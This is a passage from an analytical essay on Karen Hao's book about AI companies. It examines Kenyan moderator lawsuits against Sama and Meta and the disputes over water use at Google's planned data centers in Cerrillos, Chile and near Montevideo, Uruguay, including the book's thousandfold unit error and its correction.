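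At one of the association's events in February 2026, a speaker compared the technology companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company, which once ruled Kenya. Hao also compares AI companies to empires, and some of the workers she writes about see their own jobs that way.

### Courts and parliament in 2025 and 2026

The largest court case concerns Facebook moderators, not the people who labeled text for OpenAI. It could matter to both groups because it tests whether a client is liable for working conditions at its outsourcing firm. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, and many colleagues brought a second case in 2023. They accuse the companies of forced labor, human trafficking, unfair dismissal and harming their mental health. Both companies deny the accusations. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it but lost an appeal in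 September 2024, AP reported.

On April 22, 2026, the labor court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to face cross-examination. It also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended petition, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). These were procedural victories. Four years after the first suit, the court had not ruled on whether the companies did anything wrong. In a separate dispute, a court confirmed that outsourced workers in general can join unions and benefit from collective agreements, as Omelo and Nyarianya reported in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*.

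Kenya's government has taken the companies' side. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a town hall meeting that he was changing the law so that nobody could take Sama to court again. TIME pointed out that the bill would instead let workers sue outsourcing firms but protect clients such as Meta and OpenAI. Wanjiku (2025) explains in *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law* that under clause 10 only the outsourcing firm is liable, even if the client supplies the tools and manages the work. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, expects the existing cases to survive because they rest on constitutional rights.

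Tech workers asked the High Court to stop the bill. In June 2026 the court called the challenge premature because parliament had not settled the final text, The Star (2026) reported. In July the majority leader of the National Assembly defended clause 10 as a way to recognize remote and outsourced workers as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). A week later labor leaders were still calling for changes, according to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (2026). Both sides may be describing the clause correctly, because a worker can gain legal status as an employee of Sama and lose the chance to sue the much richer company that ordered the work.

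Broader regulation has also stalled. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee rejected a separate AI bill in October 2026 over fears that its penalties and compliance rules would hold back local innovation.

The government's main argument is about jobs, and the risk of losing them is real. Ruto said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its troubles in Kenya. In April 2026 the firm announced it would lay off 1,108 Kenyan workers after Meta ended a large contract (Nzomo 2026, *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*). But protecting Meta from lawsuits would not have obliged it to keep the contract. If Kenya competes for this work by limiting clients' liability, its neighbors can offer the same terms.

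## Chile and Uruguay: disputes over water for Google's data centers

The book's main example of a community defending its water is Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile's capital. In July 2019, nine years into a severe drought in Chile, a Google subsidiary applied to build a $200 million data center there and cool its servers with groundwater. MOSACAT, a community group that monitors local water, read all 347 pages of the filing and found that Google planned to draw up to 169 liters a second.

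### The thousandfold error

At that rate the data center would draw 5.33 billion liters a year. In the first edition, Hao wrote that this was more than 1,000 times what the whole population of Cerrillos used. She took the residents' figure from the municipal water agency, which had answered a freedom of information request with a total of 5,097,946 liters for 2019. The agency had written liters where it meant cubic meters, and a cubic meter is 1,000 liters. Dividing by the population exposes the mistake:

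| | If the agency's number is in liters | If it is in cubic meters |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' use in 2019 | 5.1 million liters | 5.1 billion liters |
| Use per person per day | 0.16 liters | 159 liters |
| Google's maximum divided by residents' use | 1,045 | 1.045 |

An adult needs to drink about two liters a day, so the first column cannot be right. Masley noticed this in November 2025 and guessed that Hao had mixed up the units herself. She replied under his post that the number had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the agency whether it meant cubic meters, but got no answer. The collaborator then spoke to journalists and organizations that had followed the dispute, and they backed the number. This was a real effort to check, but a short calculation would have been more reliable.

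In the revised sentence, the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos." Hao took full responsibility for the error, but she had already repeated the thousandfold claim in her interview with Hendrix.

### The permitted maximum and likely use

The corrected ratio assumes that the data center would draw its permitted maximum of 169 liters per second all year. Masley argues that companies ask for enough water to cover the hottest days at full load, and then use far less. He cites Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, which had the same daily limit and used 275 million gallons in a year, about 20 percent of what that limit allowed. From this he assumes 1 million gallons a day for Cerrillos. He also compares the data center's use with a larger total, the 54.1 billion liters supplied in 2019 by the municipal water system that serves about 650,000 people in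 Cerrillos and nearby areas.

| Assumed use | Liters a year | Compared with Cerrillos residents' use | Compared with the municipal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum, all year | 5.33 billion | 105% | 10% |
| 1 million gallons a day | 1.38 billion | 27% | 2.6% |

Masley's own figure for the last cell is 3 percent, because his post wrongly converts a million gallons a day to 1.767 billion liters a year.

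Hao keeps the maximum because nobody had run this data center yet and researchers don't agree on how much to discount such figures, so any discount would be a guess. Her other reason is that companies can ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the limit at three existing data centers by 48 percent, citing hotter weather.

Her first reason is fair, though it would also justify giving readers a range. Her second is weaker in Cerrillos than in Spain, because Chile's water authority stopped granting new rights to the aquifer under Santiago in November 2019. Google could have drawn more only by acquiring rights that someone else already held. But the Amazon case counts against Masley's claim that actual use is always far below the permit.

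His 20 percent figure is also based on a single location. He adds that Cerrillos is cooler than The Dalles, averaging 71°F in the hottest month compared with 88°F. But he seems to be comparing a day-and-night average for Cerrillos with an afternoon high for The Dalles, since summer afternoons in Santiago are also in the eighties.

According to WIRED, the Google data center that consumed the most water in 2024, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million gallons a day. Most of the company's other sites consumed far less. The Cerrillos data center would have been allowed to draw about 3.9 million gallons a day. That limit covers all the water drawn, while the Iowa figure excludes water the site returned. If the Iowa site returned a fifth of its water, as is typical of cooling towers, it drew about 3.4 million gallons a day. Cerrillos could therefore have come close to its limit only by using about as much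 water as any data center Google runs, which is possible but a poor default assumption.

### Whose water it was

The first edition said the data center would use drinking water taken directly from Cerrillos's public source, and Hao still called the water potable in her correction. Masley also wrote that the data center would add to demand on the municipal system. But according to the court that later reviewed the project, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), Google's subsidiary would have pumped raw groundwater from three wells on its own land, under water rights it already owned. The subsidiary even considered building a treatment plant in case minerals in the water interfered with the cooling system.

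The comparisons with household and municipal use therefore only give a sense of scale, and don't mean that Google would have taken a tenth of anyone's tap water. But the wells reached into the Santiago Central aquifer, which supplies a large part of the population, according to *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile* (Belaich, 2026). The municipal percentages don't measure the risk to residents, which was that pumping would lower the water table in a drought.

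### How the first plan failed

Chile's environmental assessment service, SEA, reviewed the project with advice from the water authority. Google modeled 30 years of pumping at the maximum rate. On January 31, 2020, the water authority objected that the model left out how rain and rivers refill the aquifer, and said it could not rule out serious harm from a predicted drop of 60 centimeters. SEA asked the authority to clarify. A week later, the authority wrote that the effects would apparently be zero.

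The authority reasoned that Google had acquired four existing water rights and moved them to Cerrillos, so the total taken from the aquifer would stay the same if the earlier holders had been pumping the water. It inferred that they had been, because none of them had paid the fee for unused rights since 2007. This argument is sensible if the facts are right, but the authority admitted that it had no field data to confirm them and that Google's information was deficient. It also expected the relocated pumping to lower water levels in other people's wells near the site, and it required monthly monitoring.

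A regional commission approved the data center on February 24. It took 50 minutes to approve that project and two others, La Tercera's *Google Chile* reports. The public had little chance to take part in the review because SEA had rejected a request for formal participation as too late. The request came one month after SEA accepted Google's filing.

The municipality and 14 residents went to court. In February 2022, while the cases were pending, Google proposed to replace the cooling towers with air-cooled chillers that would need no groundwater. In June, SEA agreed that the change did not need a new assessment. The municipality and 13 of the residents then dropped their claims, according to the legal database Climate Case Chart. The remaining resident, Claudia Fuentes Lizama, continued her case. Google's subsidiary argued that she no longer lived in Cerrillos and that the dispute over water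 was moot.

The Segundo Tribunal Ambiental disagreed. SEA's answer about air cooling had not changed the original permit, so the court still had to judge the plan to use groundwater. On February 26, 2024, it partly annulled the permit and suspended the rest until SEA reassessed the effects on the aquifer, this time taking climate change into account. No rule required SEA to consider climate change, but the court held that it should have looked at the worst case because the aquifer was so vulnerable. The judges found that nobody had properly shown the data center would not damage the aquifer, though they did not find that it would.

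That September, Google dropped its original plan and announced that it would start again with air cooling. The mayor, Lorena Facuse, also opposed the new project, according to the local outlet La Batalla.

The residents stopped Google from using the aquifer, though the ruling was only part of the reason. Google had offered to switch to air cooling two years before the ruling. The company may have had several reasons for the offer, but it faced two lawsuits, and Reuters' *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks* (2024) describes an outcry from residents and local officials about the aquifer.

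### The second plan, without an assessment

On October 16, 2026, SEA decided that the new project does not need an environmental assessment. OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026) describes a 23-hectare site with 63 air-cooling units that use no water. The site would store 695.9 tonnes of diesel, about 814,000 liters, for 44 backup generators.

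Under Chile's rules, a data center needs an assessment only if it has certain features, such as a large fuel store or a high-voltage power line. A decree from President Gabriel Boric's government, published on January 21, 2026, changed both tests (Roa Núñez, 2026, *Solicitan a CIDH pedir explicaciones a Chile por cambiar regulaciones*). It raised the limit for stored fuel from 80 tonnes to 1,000. Power lines above 23 kilovolts used to require an assessment at any length, but now do only if they are longer than two kilometers. Google's fuel store would be almost nine times the old limit, and its power line would be 400 meters long. The generators total 120 megawatts, far above the 3 megawatts at which a power plant needs an assessment, but SEA did not count them because they would run only as backup.

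In August, MOSACAT, the environmental group OLCA and several legal organizations had asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to demand an explanation from Chile. They argue that the government tailored the decree to data centers. The decree raised the limits for storing fuel by factors of 12 to 83 but didn't change those for producing or reusing it, and data centers only store fuel. The timing is consistent with their argument. Chile has a national plan for data centers, and SEA published a guide to assessing them the day before the decree appeared, according to the law firm Carey's *SEA publishes new evaluation criterion applicable to data center projects* (2026).

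The groups overstate their case when they call fuel storage the only reason data centers ever needed an assessment. The court record shows that Google's 2019 plan needed one because of its power line. Whether SEA had to review the project did not depend on the amount of water in either plan. That is a strange gap in the rules for a country with a long drought, and the decree did not close it.

The other complaint is about procedure. Google only had to submit a formal query to find out whether it needed an assessment. SEA decides such queries on the company's information and notifies only the company, and according to the groups, nobody else has the standing to appeal. OhMyGeek! adds that MOSACAT and OLCA did send SEA their objections, arguing that a query was the wrong procedure for a project with the same owner, site and budget as the one the court had stopped.

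In November the two groups took their case to a committee of Santiago's regional council. El Ciudadano's *Organizaciones denunciaron impactos que tendría data center de Google en Cerrillos* (2026) reports that they warned of noise, heat islands (areas noticeably warmer than their surroundings) and diesel leaking into the aquifer, and asked the regional government to pay for an independent study. They also still objected to the demand for water and electricity. The water objection is much weaker now, at least for cooling. The others are plausible, since air coolers blow all the servers' heat into the neighborhood and usually need more electricity than cooling towers. An assessment would normally estimate the noise and heat, but Google now doesn't have to produce one.

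Elsewhere in Santiago, Mayor Matías Toledo of Puente Alto asked SEA whether a data center planned there would get an assessment and said he did not want a repeat of Cerrillos, according to CNN Chile's *No queremos que en Puente Alto ocurra lo mismo que en Cerrillos*.

### Uruguay's confidential water figures

The amount of water Google wanted in Cerrillos was available in a public 347-page document, but Uruguay's government kept the figure for a proposed data center near Montevideo, the capital, secret. The book's account, which Masley quotes at length, follows Daniel Pena, a sociology researcher who regularly checked the environment ministry's website for large industrial projects. He found Google's proposal with the water figures marked confidential. He filed a public information request, as he had done successfully about twenty times before, but the ministry refused, calling the figures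 proprietary.

Pena sued, with a friend as his unpaid lawyer. He relied on Uruguay's constitution, which makes access to water a basic human right. He won in March 2023, after four months, and the ministry revealed that Google planned to use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day from the public supply. Hao compares this with the daily use of 55,000 people.

Soon afterwards, a drought left much of Montevideo with salty tap water, and thousands of people protested against Google and other industries. Google had not built the data center at the time, so it did not cause the shortage. Hao blames climate change and how the state allocates fresh water, more than 80 percent of which goes to industry, especially export crops. Masley replies that nearly every country uses its water in similar proportions. He is broadly right, but people with salty tap water could still reasonably object to another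 large user.

Masley also gives a figure that the book omits, which is that Montevideo's system delivers about 132 million gallons a day. Google's 2 million would have been 1.5 percent of that. He suspects that this too was an upper limit and that normal use would have been nearer 400,000 gallons, or 0.3 percent. He again bases the lower estimate on the 20 percent figure from Oregon, so 1.5 percent is safer to quote. Unlike the percentage for Cerrillos, this one is an actual share of the public supply. The 55,000 people Hao cites would be about 3 percent of the 1.7 million the system serves. That is twice Google's share of the water, because the 132 million gallons include water that households don't use.

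In late 2023, Google changed the plan to a cooling system that uses no water and cut the facility to a third of its original size. It began building the smaller version in Canelones, just outside Montevideo, in August 2024.

### Was it an ordinary trade?

Masley calls such projects a simple trade of water for tax revenue, and he has a good case on the amount of water. Neither data center would have taken most of a city's water, though the first edition of the book left readers believing something close to that about Cerrillos. But he gives tax figures for data centers in Arizona and none for Chile or Uruguay, so he doesn't show how much revenue these two projects would have brought in.

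Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, told WIRED that AI data centers will be a big problem in places already short of water. The Santiago aquifer is such a place, since the authorities had stopped granting water rights there because demand exceeded supply.

The complaints about secrecy and consent are harder to answer with percentages. A fair trade requires both sides to know the terms, and Uruguayans learned the main one only because Pena went to court. The terms were also negotiable. Google found that it could cool both data centers without water by using more electricity, but it switched only after people objected. If residents of Cerrillos had accepted the first offer, the company would have had the right to pump 169 liters a second from a shrinking aquifer for decades. Masley himself says he would not lecture people in a distant country about what to build.

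Similar disputes happen in richer countries. For months in 2022, a city in Oregon fought a newspaper to avoid disclosing the water use of a Google data center, which it called a trade secret. WIRED reports that Google started publishing figures for its data centers after that case, and estimates like Masley's depend on such figures. The similarity doesn't excuse the secrecy, but it weakens the comparison with colonial empires, because Google and local officials treated Oregonians much like Uruguayans.

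The two cases are also weaker evidence about AI than their place in the book suggests. Google filed its first Chilean plan in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT. Pena must have found the Uruguayan proposal by about November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Data centers of that period mostly ran search, email, video and cloud storage, and Google would probably have wanted both sites even without chatbots. The link to scaling is stronger for later data centers. Belaich counts 36 operating in Chile and another 34 planned, mostly on the outskirts of Santiago, and attributes the boom to AI.
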